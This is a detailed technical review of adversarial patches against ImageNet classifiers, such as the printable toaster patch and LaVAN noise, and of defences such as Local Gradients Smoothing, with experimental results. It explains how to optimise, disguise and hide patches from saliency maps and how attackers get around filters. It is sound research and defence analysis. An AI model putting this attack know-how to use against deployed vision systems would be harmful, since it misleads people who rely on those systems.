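The experiments used five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. Brown and colleagues compared three attacks and a control:

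- The white-box ensemble attack trains one patch on all five networks and averages its success over them.
- The white-box single-model attack trains and tests a patch on one network.
- The black-box attack trains a patch on four networks and tests it on the fifth.
- The control is a picture of a real toaster, pasted in like a patch.

Training on several networks works much like training for several viewpoints. If a pattern exploits a quirk of one network, the gradients of the others do little to reinforce it. The optimisation therefore favours patterns that work on all of them, and these are more likely to fool an unfamiliar network. Holding out one network tests this, though perhaps not very severely. All five learned from the same photographs, and VGG16 and VGG19 are so similar that holding out either one leaves a very similar network in training.

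The control, a toaster photo of the same size as the patch, matters because a picture that contains a toaster arguably deserves the label "toaster". The photo did much worse than the patches, so the computed pattern adds something that an ordinary picture of a toaster does not. The difference should shrink as the inserted picture grows, since a large enough toaster photo also changes the label.

Brown and colleagues tested each patch size on 400 randomly chosen test pictures, pasting the patch at a random position in each. Karmon and colleagues read the published curves as showing that a white-box patch had to cover about 10% of the picture to succeed about 90% of the time. With 400 pictures, a 90% success rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

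That is large compared with some other digital attacks. Brown and colleagues cite an attack that fools a classifier on most 32 by 32 pictures by changing a single pixel, or 0.1% of the area. A patch needs more area because it has to produce a chosen label on any picture, at any position, while the one-pixel attacker computes a new change for every picture and accepts any wrong label.

A patch placed at random sometimes covers the main object. This is a less serious problem here than it would be if any wrong label counted as a success. A large grey square could also cause a wrong label by hiding a dog, but hiding the dog gives the network no particular reason to answer "toaster".

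Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) independently tested the toaster patch in *SentiNet*, a paper on detecting such attacks. The patch fooled VGG16 on 338 of 400 pictures (84.5%) when it covered about a quarter of the area, and on 369 (92%) when they pasted in two copies. This confirms that the attack works, but at a lower rate than the published curves suggest for such a large patch. They don't discuss the difference, but some of it may arise because they tested one network, whereas the ensemble figure averages five.

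### Disguised patches

The toaster patch is conspicuous, and Brown and colleagues also tried to make it look innocent. One way is to require every pixel of the patch to stay within ε of some ordinary starting image:

$$\| p - p_{orig} \|_\infty < \epsilon$$

For the disguise they tested, they instead penalised the overall distance from a tie-dye pattern and gave the patch the outline of a peace sign. The disguised patch kept much of its effectiveness, but Karmon and colleagues report that it had to cover about 35% of the picture to achieve a success rate similar to the plain patch's at 10%. A square covering 35% of the picture is 59% as wide as the picture.

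Sharma and colleagues describe the same trade-off in later patches made to resemble QR codes. The attacker can use fewer pixel values when the patch has to look more like an ordinary design. Brown and colleagues doubt that attackers always need to disguise the patch, because many systems run without a person checking each picture, and a passer-by who notices the sticker may take it for art.

### The banana and the phone app

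Brown and colleagues printed the ensemble patch on a standard colour printer. VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the printed patch on the table, the classification changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. VGG16 was one of the five networks used to train the patch, so this was a white-box attack. They made a video of the attack but give no success rate for printed patches.

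Chou and colleagues filmed a banana with and without a printed patch beside it, in a variety of positions and orientations. VGG16 labelled all 610 frames without the patch correctly, and the patch fooled it in all 541 frames that contained it. Frames from one video resemble each other, so this is much weaker evidence than 541 separate scenes would be, but it does rule out a lucky camera angle as the explanation for the banana photograph.

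The appendix to *Adversarial Patch* contains a printable copy of the sticker, with advice to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. Brown and colleagues varied the sticker's position, size and rotation in the plane of the picture during training. Their description of the training doesn't mention perspective or lighting, both of which the turtle experiment had simulated. They still write that an attacker needs no prior knowledge of the lighting or camera angle. That seems plausible for a sticker on an ordinary tabletop, but they didn't measure how far the camera could move or how much the light could change before the attack failed.

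They also tried the sticker on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app for phones. It had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the image, more than in the banana photograph. They suggest that it worked poorly because they hadn't optimised it for printing, as Sharif and colleagues had done with the glasses. The app's unknown model may also have weakened the effect, and the test can't separate the two causes. The app gave the weakest result of these tests, but it is the most relevant to a real attacker, who would usually face a printed patch and an unknown model together.

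### Localised visible noise on a single picture

Karmon and colleagues published LaVAN ("localised and visible adversarial noise") in January 2018, a few weeks after the toaster patch. They wanted to know how small a region of noise could mislead a good classifier without covering any of the main object, and what that might reveal about the network. They weren't trying to build a physical attack.

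Their procedure starts with a picture, a target label and a mask, and it replaces the pixels under the mask with noise, initially all zeros. It then repeats these steps:

1. Run Inception v3 on the picture and find the label with the highest score.
2. Compute how the target's score and the top label's score change with each pixel under the mask.
3. Change the noise so that the target's score rises relative to the top label's.
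4. Stop once the target reaches 90% probability, or after 10,000 rounds.

With M for the network's raw scores (the logits), x′ for the picture with the noise in place and ε for a small step size, the third step is

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \epsilon \left( \nabla M_{target}(x') - \nabla M_{top}(x') \right)$$

The printed algorithm has a minus sign before the step, which would be right for a loss that the attacker wants to reduce, but with logits the sign has to be plus. It also fails once the target has the highest score, because the two gradients are then equal and cancel, so the noise would stop improving before it reached 90%. The working code presumably subtracted the original label's score, as the paper's main equation does, or that of the highest-scoring other label.

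Raising the target class's score while lowering the original class's score is more efficient than raising the target's score alone. Suppose an image scores 9 for "killer whale" and 2 for "baseball". Brightening one pixel raises "baseball" by 0.5 and lowers "killer whale" by 1, which narrows the gap by 1.5. An attacker who considered only the "baseball" score would instead brighten a pixel that raises it by 1, even if that also raised "killer whale" by 1.5 and widened the gap.

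Logits also give the attacker a more useful gradient than probabilities. If there are only two labels and the logit for "baseball" is 7 below the other, the probability of "baseball" is about 0.09%. Raising its logit by 0.1 adds only about 0.01 percentage points, so the gradient of the probability is almost zero when the attack is furthest from succeeding.

Karmon and colleagues used two kinds of noise. In the "image domain", they clipped each value to between 0 and 1 after every step, so an ordinary image file could store the result. In the "network domain", values could fall outside that range. A value of 5 would be five times as bright as white, and Karmon and colleagues compared such noise to shining a very bright torch into someone's eyes. Image files can't store this noise and printers can't print it, so an attacker would have to feed the numbers directly into the network. Sharma and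 colleagues report that DPatch, an early patch against object detectors, also had values outside the valid range.

The single-picture experiment used network-domain noise. The patch was 42 by 42 pixels, covered 2% of the picture, and was placed near a corner to avoid the main object. The target label reached at least 90% probability in 79% of trials and was the top prediction in 91%. In 98% of trials, the top prediction was no longer the original label.

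The paper gives the number of trials inconsistently. It describes 100 combinations of picture, target and location, then reports success in 79% of 110 combinations, and later in 75 of 100. The difference between 75% and 79% is within chance variation for a sample of this size, so it doesn't affect the conclusion.

A much bigger limitation is that the noise had to be placed exactly. When Karmon and colleagues moved it by a single pixel in any direction, the network returned to the original label with high confidence. The noise also failed on other pictures, unless they copied a wide border of the original picture along with it. It evidently worked in combination with the pixels around it.

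### Noise that works at many positions

To make a universal version, Karmon and colleagues chose a random picture from a training set of 100 and a random position at every step. They stopped when the target class had reached 90% probability in 30 consecutive steps. This method is very close to the one used for the toaster patch, but it uses a different loss and does not vary the size or angle.

A toy model shows why optimising a patch over random positions keeps it from failing when it shifts by one pixel. Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum of the pixels in a row, with weights that alternate between 3 and −1. The attacker controls four neighbouring cells, can set each between −1 and 1, and needs a score above 3. For a fixed position starting on a weight of 3, the best pattern is (1, −1, 1, −1), which scores 8. If the patch moves by one pixel, each cell gets the other weight and the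 score falls to −8.

If the position varies during training, each cell is multiplied by 3 and by −1 equally often. Its average weight is 1, so the gradient raises all four cells. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 4 at both positions, which is half the fixed pattern's best score but still enough. Real networks are similarly sensitive to alignment. For example, the first layer of Inception v3 applies its filters at every second pixel, so shifting the noise by one pixel changes which part of it each filter receives. Training on randomly chosen pictures similarly removes the dependence on particular surroundings.

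Karmon and colleagues made patches for 14 target labels in each domain and pasted each one into the bottom right corner of 100 new pictures. The table also repeats the single-picture results.

| Noise | Target at 90% or more | Target on top | Original label lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single picture, network domain | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Universal, network domain | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Universal, image domain | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

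Making the noise universal greatly reduced confidence but hardly changed how often the target class ranked first. Restricting the noise to valid pixel values lowered that rate by about 15 more percentage points. The image-domain row is the relevant one for altered image files, and its success rate is either 28% or 79%, depending on how success is defined.

In another test, they moved each network-domain patch across every test picture, two pixels at a time. On average, the target reached 90% probability at 83% of positions, and the original label disappeared at 97%. The two-pixel steps didn't directly repeat the one-pixel shift, but training had covered all positions. Confident success was much more common here than in the bottom right corner, where it was 43%. Many of the other positions were nearer the middle, where the patch could cover the main object, so the corner figure is better evidence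 that the noise works from the side.

Success also depended heavily on the source and target labels. With image-domain noise on pictures of bananas, the average target score was 0.98 for "baseball" and 0.06 for "volcano". On pictures of academic gowns, the average was only 0.18 for "baseball" and at most 0.02 for each of the other 13 targets. Karmon and colleagues tentatively suggest that a small patch can imitate the stitching and texture of a baseball more easily than the overall shape of a volcano. Many of their patches look like miniature versions of the target, with fur or eyes. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) also found that success varied strongly with the target label, so an average over 14 targets may not predict success on another target.

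The LaVAN patches were always upright and the same size, and they were never printed or photographed. LaVAN by itself therefore provides no evidence about the effects of viewpoint or lighting. Sharma and colleagues describe LaVAN as lacking robustness to rotation and location. LaVAN's universal results contradict this description for location but not for rotation.

Brown and colleagues designed the toaster patch to work on five networks, at many sizes and angles, whereas Karmon and colleagues designed LaVAN to work on one network, at one size and one angle. Because of this difference, LaVAN's covering 2% of the area, compared with 10% for the toaster patch, doesn't show that it is five times as efficient.

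### Why do patches work?

Brown and colleagues suggest that the attack works because of how classifiers are trained. A training photograph may contain several objects but has only one label, so the network has to learn which object is most salient, or stands out most. They argue that the attack exploits this by producing inputs "much more salient than objects in the real world". If so, an object detector should report a toaster where the patch is and still find the banana next to it.

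Karmon and colleagues tested this idea and came to the opposite view. They took pictures that their noise had caused the network to mislabel and changed all the pixels step by step, following the gradient, until the original label returned. They then mapped where the changes had accumulated, reasoning that most should be in the patch if it had captured the network's decision.

Corrections that pushed a picture towards its true label often fell at least partly outside the patch. For a killer whale labelled "baseball", they fell partly on the patch and partly on the whale's body. For a sports car labelled "iPod" with 98% confidence, they strengthened the front of the car and barely changed the patch. The pattern was the same when the corrections pushed the picture away from "iPod" instead of towards "sports car".

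They measured this on 2,800 pictures by finding the 42 by 42 window with the most correction in each, judged by either its largest value or its sum. They then counted how often that window overlapped the patch.

| Noise | Direction of the repair | By largest value | By sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network domain | Towards the original label | 0.4% | 0.15% |
| Network domain | Away from the target | 0.5% | 0.13% |
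| Image domain | Towards the original label | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Image domain | Away from the target | 0.7% | 5.2% |

The paper doesn't give a chance level, but a window has 258 × 258 possible positions, and 42 × 42 of them touch a patch in the corner, so a randomly chosen window would overlap the patch 2.7% of the time. Most of the results are well below that. The two sums for image-domain noise are about twice the chance level, so on that measure this noise did attract some extra correction, though overlap was still rare.

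However, the part of an image where an error is easiest to correct may not be the part that caused it. For example, a model might answer "iPod" when a total is above zero. The car contributes −4. The patch produces a signal of 15, but the model caps its contribution at 10, so the total is 6. Removing the patch brings the total to −4 and restores "car", so the patch is entirely responsible for the error. But reducing its signal from 15 to 14.9 doesn't change the total, so its gradient is zero, and a repair that follows the gradient will change the car instead. Nobody has shown that Inception v3 behaves exactly like this, but the example shows that LaVAN's maps can't rule out a dominant patch.

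### Later evidence on salience

In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) argue that the patch must be the cause of the wrong label, because the attacker changed nothing else. An interpretation map that doesn't highlight the patch therefore fails to identify the cause.

They used Grad-CAM, a common method for showing which regions of a picture support a label. For a label c it computes a heat value at each position (i, j) in one of the network's late layers:

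$$G^c_{ij} = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Here A is the strength of feature k at that position, and α is the average gradient of the label's score with respect to that feature. Suppose two features have α values of 2 and −1. If their strengths are 5 and 1 at the patch, the heat there is 2 × 5 − 1 × 1 = 9. If their strengths are 1 and 4 at the dog, the sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, so the heat is set to 0. Because the method multiplies sensitivity by strength, a region with very strong features stands out, though it may not in LaVAN's gradient maps.

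On this measure, ordinary patches were highly salient. They covered 8.2% of the picture, in a corner, and held 62% to 76% of the heat. But when Subramanya and colleagues added a penalty for heat inside the patch to the attacker's loss, most of it disappeared and the attack usually still worked:

| Network | Heat in an ordinary patch | Heat in a hidden patch | Hidden patch's success with the target label |
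|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 76.3% | 6.8% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9% | 8.2% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.3% | 5.3% | 93.6% |

Grad-CAM failed to highlight some patches even without the penalty. One test used universal patches on a network given extra training to produce accurate heat maps. The ordinary patch for the target class "bus" contained 0.0% of the heat and succeeded in 92.6% of cases, and the one for "plant" contained 1.1% and succeeded in 98.7%. For 17 of the 20 target classes, however, the ordinary patch contained almost half of the heat or more.

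Chou and colleagues found it much harder to hide a patch from Grad-CAM. They tried several balances between fooling VGG16 and avoiding Grad-CAM, optimised 40 patches at each, and tested every patch on 100 pictures. Even at the best balance, only about 10% of attempts did both. They conclude that Grad-CAM captures something the attack needs. The hidden patches of Subramanya and colleagues are evidence against that as a general rule. The two experiments used different criteria for "hidden", and most of Subramanya and colleagues' successful hidden patches didn't have to work on many pictures, which may be why they were easier to make. But a universal version, made to work on many pictures, also succeeded for most targets on the network with extra training, so that difference alone can't explain the gap.

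A cruder test covers small parts of the picture in turn and records how far the label's score falls, which comes closer to measuring what would happen without the patch. On the network with extra training, ordinary patches accounted for 80% of the effect. Patches designed to hide from Grad-CAM were only partly hidden from this test, accounting for 32% of the effect, about four times their share of the area.

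*Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that universal patches usually produce feature vectors with very large norms, meaning that the values in the network's deep layers are unusually large. *Jujutsu* (2021) gives an intuitive reason: a patch needs a disproportionately large influence on the output to dominate the prediction on any input. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021) found that attacks that change a few pixels shift the salient region towards those pixels, whereas faint noise over the whole picture spreads salience out.

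Patches also don't seem to depend much on covering important evidence. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* compared placing a patch over the most salient part of a picture with placing it elsewhere. Covering the salient part gave a slight advantage that was not statistically significant. Placing the patch in the same kind of location as in training mattered more.

On balance, the evidence favours Brown and colleagues for ordinary universal patches, if "salient" means having an outsized effect on the network's response. It doesn't support the stronger claim that a patch must show up on a saliency map, since attackers can avoid at least some maps and occasionally do so by accident. Defences that use a saliency map to find the patch therefore depend on the attacker not having hidden it from that map. Local Gradients Smoothing avoids this problem because it doesn't use the model. Salience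 is still not a full explanation of why patches work, and *DOEPatch* (2023), which studies patches against detectors, says that no comprehensive one exists.

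## 2018: how Local Gradients Smoothing works and what it was reported to stop

A defender has to find a patch before removing it from a picture, and two papers from 2018 proposed different ways to find one. Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, searched for the pixels that most influenced the network's answer. Naseer and colleagues, who developed LGS, searched for sharp contrast without using the network. They compared LGS with Hayes's method and several general-purpose image filters.

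### The patch as a watermark

Hayes treats the patch as a watermark stamped on the picture, so removing it becomes a standard photo-repair problem called inpainting. A defender who knows where the patch is can discard those pixels and fill the hole from its edge inwards. Each missing pixel gets a weighted average of predictions from nearby known pixels, and each prediction continues the local trend in brightness. If a known pixel has the value 0.40 and brightness rises by 0.05 per pixel towards the hole, the prediction is 0.45. If another known pixel gives 0.55 with equal weight, the missing pixel becomes 0.50.

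Hayes tested this on 400 ImageNet pictures. With VGG-19, the repair undid 99% of successful targeted LaVAN attacks when the noise covered 2% of the picture, and 68.5% when it covered a quarter. But an attacker won't tell the defender where the patch is, so Hayes also built a "blind" version that has to find it:

1. Run the network and compute a saliency map, which gives each pixel's influence on the score of the predicted label.
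2. Keep the pixels with strong influence and join up those that lie close together.
3. Discard any region below a minimum size.
4. Set every pixel in the remaining regions to black.

The blind version therefore leaves a black hole in the picture unfilled. It assumes that influence is densely packed in a patch but spread more thinly across a natural picture. Karmon and colleagues had found that the patch was often not the most salient area in their gradient maps, but Hayes computed the map differently, and the method usually worked on small patches. When the patch covered 2% of the picture, VGG-19 recovered from 98% of targeted LaVAN attacks and 96% of toaster attacks. At 10% of the area, the rates fell to 67% and 54%. The method also did worse against weak attacks, in which the attacker stopped as soon as any wrong label came first. It undid only 63% of these at 2% of the area, apparently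 because such noise stands out less on the map.

Clean pictures are a bigger problem, because they also have a most influential region, and it is usually the object itself. The filter may remove the dog from a photograph of a dog on a lawn. Hayes reports that the blind version caused errors on 12% of clean pictures, which lowered VGG-19's accuracy from 74.2% to 65.4%. Naseer and colleagues ran it on Inception v3 with all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set and measured a much larger drop, from 75.61% to 52.77%.

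With a LaVAN patch covering 2% of the picture, the same filter scored 67.70%, 15 percentage points higher than without a patch. The likely reason is that the filter blacks out the patch instead of the object.

Hayes also got round the defence by scattering the same number of altered pixels over the whole picture. This cut the recovery rate from 98% to 4.6%, although noise spread out like this is no longer a patch.

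### From image gradients to darker pixels

Naseer and colleagues had noticed that both LaVAN noise and the toaster patch contain a lot of sharp, fine detail packed into one place, which makes them stand out in a map of the image gradient. LGS computes the gradient's strength at every pixel and rescales it so that the weakest value in the picture becomes 0 and the strongest becomes 1:

$$g(x) = \frac{\| \nabla x(a,b) \| - \| \nabla x(a,b) \|_{min}}{\| \nabla x(a,b) \|_{max} - \| \nabla x(a,b) \|_{min}}$$

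It then divides this map into windows of 15 by 15 pixels that overlap by 5, so each window starts ten pixels after the last. A picture 299 pixels wide and high has roughly 840 of them. If the mean of g in a window is above 0.1, LGS keeps the window's values. Otherwise it sets them all to zero. Putting the windows back together gives a cleaned map, ḡ. (A pixel can lie in up to four windows, and the paper's formulas don't specify what happens when one window keeps its value and another sets it to zero.)

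Finally, LGS multiplies each pixel by a factor that depends on the cleaned map:

$$T(x) = x * (1 - \lambda * \bar{g})$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the filter, and the product λ·ḡ is clipped to between 0 and 1 so that no pixel becomes negative. With λ = 2.3, a pixel of 0.8 where ḡ is 0.3 has a product of 0.69 and becomes 0.8 × (1 − 0.69) = 0.248. Any pixel where ḡ exceeds 1/2.3, or about 0.435, turns completely black. With λ = 1.5, the threshold rises to about 0.667.

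| Value of ḡ | Pixel of 0.8 after LGS, λ = 1.5 | Pixel of 0.8 after LGS, λ = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.1 | 0.680 | 0.616 |
| 0.3 | 0.440 | 0.248 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

LGS darkens pixels rather than blurring them, so the word "smoothing" is a little misleading. A blur would move neighbouring values of 0.9 and 0.1 towards 0.5. If ḡ is 0.3 at both pixels, LGS with λ = 2.3 turns them into 0.279 and 0.031. The contrast shrinks only because both values move closer to black. Naseer and colleagues suggest adding a blur inside the suspicious region as a possible extension.

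### What happens to a patch, a sky and a hedge

Suppose g averages 0.5 in a noisy patch. The patch's windows pass the test, and with λ = 2.3 most of its pixels turn black. A clear sky, where g might be around 0.02, stays unchanged because its windows fail the test.

The windows also protect outlines. If a flat sea meets a flat sky along a sharp horizon, g is 1 along that line, and without the windows LGS would turn the horizon black. But a line one pixel thick covers only 15 of the 225 pixels in a window, so the window's mean is 15/225 = 0.067, and LGS leaves the line unchanged. Naseer and colleagues introduced the windows because they found that darkening every sharp pixel damaged the structure of clean images and lowered accuracy.

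Dense foliage doesn't get this protection. If g averages 0.2 across a hedge, every window passes the threshold, and a typical pixel keeps only 54% of its brightness. LGS can't distinguish a hedge from a patch with the same amount of fine contrast, and fur, gravel and printed text can cause the same problem. This causes some of the errors on clean pictures, and it is worst when the texture belongs to the object the network has to recognise.

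Because of the normalisation, every value of g depends on the strongest edge anywhere in the picture. Suppose the gradients in a fairly smooth patch average 0.12, and those in the whole picture range from 0 to 0.5. The patch's average g is then 0.24, and LGS removes more than half of its brightness. If a glint of sunlight on a dark car in the opposite corner adds a gradient of 1.4, the patch's average g drops to 0.086. The windows covering the patch then fail the test, and LGS leaves it untouched.

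The same effect can help the defender. A harsh patch often contains the strongest edges in the picture, so it lowers g everywhere else and LGS darkens the hedge less. This may partly explain why, in the main experiment, LGS did almost as well on pictures with a small patch as on clean ones.

### Results on ImageNet

Naseer and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on the full validation set. They computed separate LaVAN noise for each picture, aimed it at a random wrong label and placed it at a random position near the border, where it was least likely to cover the object. The attack ran for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if it reached 99% confidence.

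This was the single-picture, fixed-position version of LaVAN. Karmon and colleagues had tested that version with pixel values outside the valid range, but Naseer and colleagues describe noise with values anywhere between 0 and 1. The difference matters for a test of LGS because values far outside the range would create gradients stronger than any natural edge, making the patch very easy to separate from the rest of the picture after normalisation.

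The table gives the share of pictures that Inception v3 labelled correctly:

| Defence | No patch | 2% patch | 3% patch | 4% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.61% | 11.00% | 2.79% | 0.78% |
| LGS, λ = 2.3 | 71.05% | 70.90% | 69.84% | 69.37% |
| LGS, λ = 1.5 | 72.72% | 67.68% | 64.13% | 55.67% |
| Digital watermarking | 52.77% | 67.70% | 66.19% | 64.57% |
| Median filter, window of 3 | 70.59% | 63.90% | 62.15% | 59.81% |
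| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.04% | 45.00% | 33.72% | 22.04% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 60.25% | 53.10% | 48.73% | 43.59% |
| Total variance minimisation | 70.21% | 14.48% | 4.64% | 1.73% |
| Three bits per colour | 72.83% | 13.4% | 3.89% | 1.25% |

With λ = 2.3, LGS restored most of the lost accuracy at all three patch sizes, but it lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 4.56 percentage points, or about 2,280 more errors in 50,000. Against 2% patches, it raised accuracy on attacked pictures by 59.9 points, so it increases the total number of correct labels only if more than about 7% of pictures contain a patch. A defender might still want it when attacks are rarer, if an error caused by an attacker does much more harm than an ordinary one.

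A weaker setting of λ = 1.5 raises accuracy on clean pictures by 1.67 points, but lowers accuracy under attack by 3.2 points for the 2% patch and 13.7 points for the 4% patch. The larger drop is plausible because weaker darkening leaves more of the pattern intact, and a larger patch contains more of it.

Watermarking did nearly as well as LGS under attack, and its main disadvantage in this comparison is that it damages clean pictures. The median filter, a standard tool, reduces accuracy on clean pictures about as much as LGS does, and it trailed LGS by 7 to 10 points under attack. That is a clear lead for LGS, but a much smaller one than its lead over JPEG compression.

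### Why filtering the whole picture works less well

Most of the other filters in the table came from research on faint noise spread over the whole picture. Naseer and colleagues chose one setting of each for their later tests so that accuracy on clean pictures was roughly equal across the filters. At those settings, several of the filters barely affected the patch.

JPEG compression shows why. If it rounds the strength of a frequency to the nearest multiple of 20, faint noise with a strength of 8 rounds to zero, while patch noise with a strength of 207 rounds to 200 and loses about 3%. Coarser rounding would damage the patch more, but it applies to the object too. At quality 10, accuracy under the 2% patch rises to 53.10%, while accuracy on clean images falls to 60.25%.

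Reducing the number of brightness levels has a similar weakness. Three bits allow eight levels, so a patch value of 0.95 becomes 1 and 0.05 becomes 0, which if anything increases the pattern's contrast. Total variance minimisation looks for a picture that has less total variation but stays close to the original. It can smooth away faint noise with little change to the picture, but the patch mostly survives because flattening it would change the picture a lot.

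The median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. It removes a single bright pixel among dark ones whether its value is 0.6 or 1, so strong noise has less of an advantage than it does against JPEG. But the filter also removes fine detail from the object. When it is applied to the whole picture, one setting has to be strong enough to suppress the patch and weak enough to preserve everything else. LGS can be much stronger because it acts on only part of the picture.

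Naseer and colleagues show the difference on a photograph of a sandpiper, a small wading bird. A patch made the classifier label it "toaster" with 94% confidence. LGS restored the label "sandpiper" with 89% confidence, the median filter with 55% and JPEG compression with 28%. After total variance minimisation, the classifier still labelled it "toaster", with 90% confidence.

### The toaster test

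For the toaster patch of Brown and colleagues, the experiment was smaller. A patch of 95 by 95 pixels, about 10% of the area, would often have covered the object if placed at random. Naseer and colleagues therefore prepared 1,000 pictures that Inception v3 labelled "toaster" with at least 90% confidence, and then applied each filter:

| Defence | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| LGS, λ = 2.3 | 90.5% |
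| Digital watermarking | 80% |
| Median filter | 49.1% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 45% |
| Total variance minimisation | 1% |
| Three bits per colour | 0% |

The 90.5% for this large patch isn't directly comparable with the roughly 70% that LGS reached against the small LaVAN patches. The 70% was measured on a set that included pictures Inception v3 gets wrong even without a patch, while the 1,000 toaster pictures were probably ones it originally got right. Dividing the LaVAN results by the undefended clean accuracy of 75.61% gives about 94% for the 2% patch and 92% for the 4% patch. On that rough basis, the figure falls slightly as the patch grows, reaching 90.5% for the 10% patch.

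With 1,000 pictures, the margin of error is about two percentage points, but how the pictures were selected adds more uncertainty. The paper doesn't state how many different patches they contained. If they all contained the same one, the experiment shows only how LGS handles one pattern against many backgrounds. The pictures also included only attacks that had worked with high confidence, which leaves out weaker and possibly smoother patches.

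### The work per picture

LGS needs some subtractions, a rescaling, an average for each window and one multiplication per pixel value. It never runs the network. Watermarking runs the network forwards and backwards to get the saliency map, then forwards again on the repaired picture. Hayes measured 0.19 to 0.38 seconds per picture for the blind version on 2% patches, against less than 0.01 seconds for inpainting at a known location. Naseer and colleagues ran all their experiments, including LGS, on an ordinary desktop with a quad-core processor.

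### Other patches and another network

The *PyTorch implementation of Local Gradients Smoothing* doesn't include patches, so anyone repeating the experiments with it has to supply new ones. For *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) made new patches with an iterative form of the fast gradient sign method. When they computed the patches without taking the defence into account, Inception v3 with LGS scored 78%, 75% and 71% at the three sizes, and VGG-19 with watermarking scored 56%, 49% and 45%. The LGS figures broadly confirm the original result. However, 78% is higher than the 75.61% that Naseer and colleagues measured with no attack, so the two groups probably used different pictures or counted differently.

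Cheng and Wang's *Enhanced Local Gradient Smoothing* reported a less favourable result in 2022, adding a second network to the tests. They trained universal patches separately against Inception v3 and VGG16 and pasted them near the top right corner of 5,000 pictures. The patches had the same three sizes in pixels as before, but the pictures were 400 pixels wide, so the largest patch covered only 2.2% of the area. The attacker again didn't take LGS into account.

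| Network and defence | No patch | 42-pixel patch | 52-pixel patch | 60-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, none | 78.70% | 12.36% | 9.96% | 5.92% |
| Inception v3, LGS with λ = 2.3 | 77.66% | 77.40% | 77.18% | 76.98% |
| VGG16, none | 72.24% | 0.32% | 0.48% | 0.33% |
| VGG16, LGS with λ = 2.3 | 68.64% | 55.60% | 36.48% | 20.74% |
| VGG16, LGS with λ = 3.5 | 64.28% | 62.32% | 59.26% | 54.10% |

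On Inception v3, LGS worked extremely well and lowered clean accuracy by only about one point. On VGG16, the same λ failed on about four in five pictures with the largest patch. Raising λ to 3.5 restored most of the accuracy but reduced accuracy on clean pictures by 8 points. Cheng and Wang also report a higher window threshold of 0.2. If they used it for plain LGS as well, which their description suggests, it could account for some of the difference from the original results, but it can't easily explain the gap between the two networks, which had the same settings.

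Two explanations seem possible. VGG16 may react more strongly to what remains of a darkened patch, which would fit the near-total success of the undefended attacks on it, or the patches trained against VGG16 may have had weaker image gradients. Either way, the strong results with λ = 2.3 depended partly on Inception v3, and a defender with another network would have to choose λ again.

Cheng and Wang tried to improve LGS by combining it with the idea behind watermarking. Their best version darkens a pixel only if it lies in a region that has strong contrast and that the saliency map marks as important, so a hedge in the background usually isn't darkened. With λ = 2.3, this raised VGG16's clean accuracy from 68.64% to 70.48%, but accuracy under the largest patch rose only from 20.74% to 21.50%. The main problem with LGS on VGG16 therefore seems to have been that it darkened the patch too little,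 rather than that it darkened the wrong places. The combined method also loses one of the advantages of LGS because it needs an extra run of the network.

They also found that starting the optimisation from a picture resembling the target label, such as a baseball, instead of from random noise produced a patch with far less fine contrast. This patch also achieved a lower loss, so it was a better attack on the training objective. They don't report how LGS performed against these patches, but the finding suggests that the strong image gradients LGS depends on come partly from the common choice to start from noise. An attacker who had never heard of LGS could get a smoother patch just by starting from a different picture.

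### Print, shape and a better-informed attacker

Naseer and colleagues describe only patches inserted digitally, and mention no photograph of a printed one. This is a large gap, because the toaster patch was meant to be printed. Some changes made by the camera shouldn't affect LGS. If the whole photograph is half as bright, every gradient halves and the normalised values stay the same. But anything that weakens only the patch's contrast, such as dull printing or a shadow across the sticker, lowers its g relative to the rest of the scene. Distance can also lower it, because the patch's fine detail is lost while the outlines of large objects are still sharp. If such a patch still fooled the network, it would be harder to detect with LGS.

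The experiments also used only square patches, and for LaVAN only noise that works at a single position and fails when it moves by one pixel. JPEG compression and reduced colour depth worked poorly against this noise, so it evidently survives small changes to its values. This suggests that not just any filter would break it, despite its sensitivity to position. Cheng and Wang's patches, which they trained to work on many pictures, were no harder for LGS to stop on Inception v3 than the LaVAN noise.

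Naseer and colleagues recommend a three-stage defence rather than LGS alone: a detector that rejects heavily altered pictures, then a filter such as LGS, then a network trained on adversarial examples. For all the accuracy figures above, the attackers computed their patches without the filter. Naseer and colleagues also tried an attack that made some allowance for the filter, and reported that LGS was the most robust defence against it. Chiang and colleagues broke LGS in 2020 by including the smoothing step in the attacker's gradient, but *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the earlier finding.

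## 2018 onward: attackers who know that the smoothing is there

LGS is a published method, so an attacker can include the filter when computing a patch. The attacker then needs a useful loss gradient through both the filter and the network. The standard way to get one appeared in February 2018, shortly before LGS.

### Getting a gradient through a filter

Some filters stop an attack only because they remove the gradient it needs. Reducing a picture to eight brightness levels, for example, turns pixel values of 0.52 and 0.53 both into 0.571. Because a slight change to a pixel usually has no effect on what the network receives, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack makes no progress. A larger change would fool the network as easily as before, but the attacker can't use the gradient to find it.

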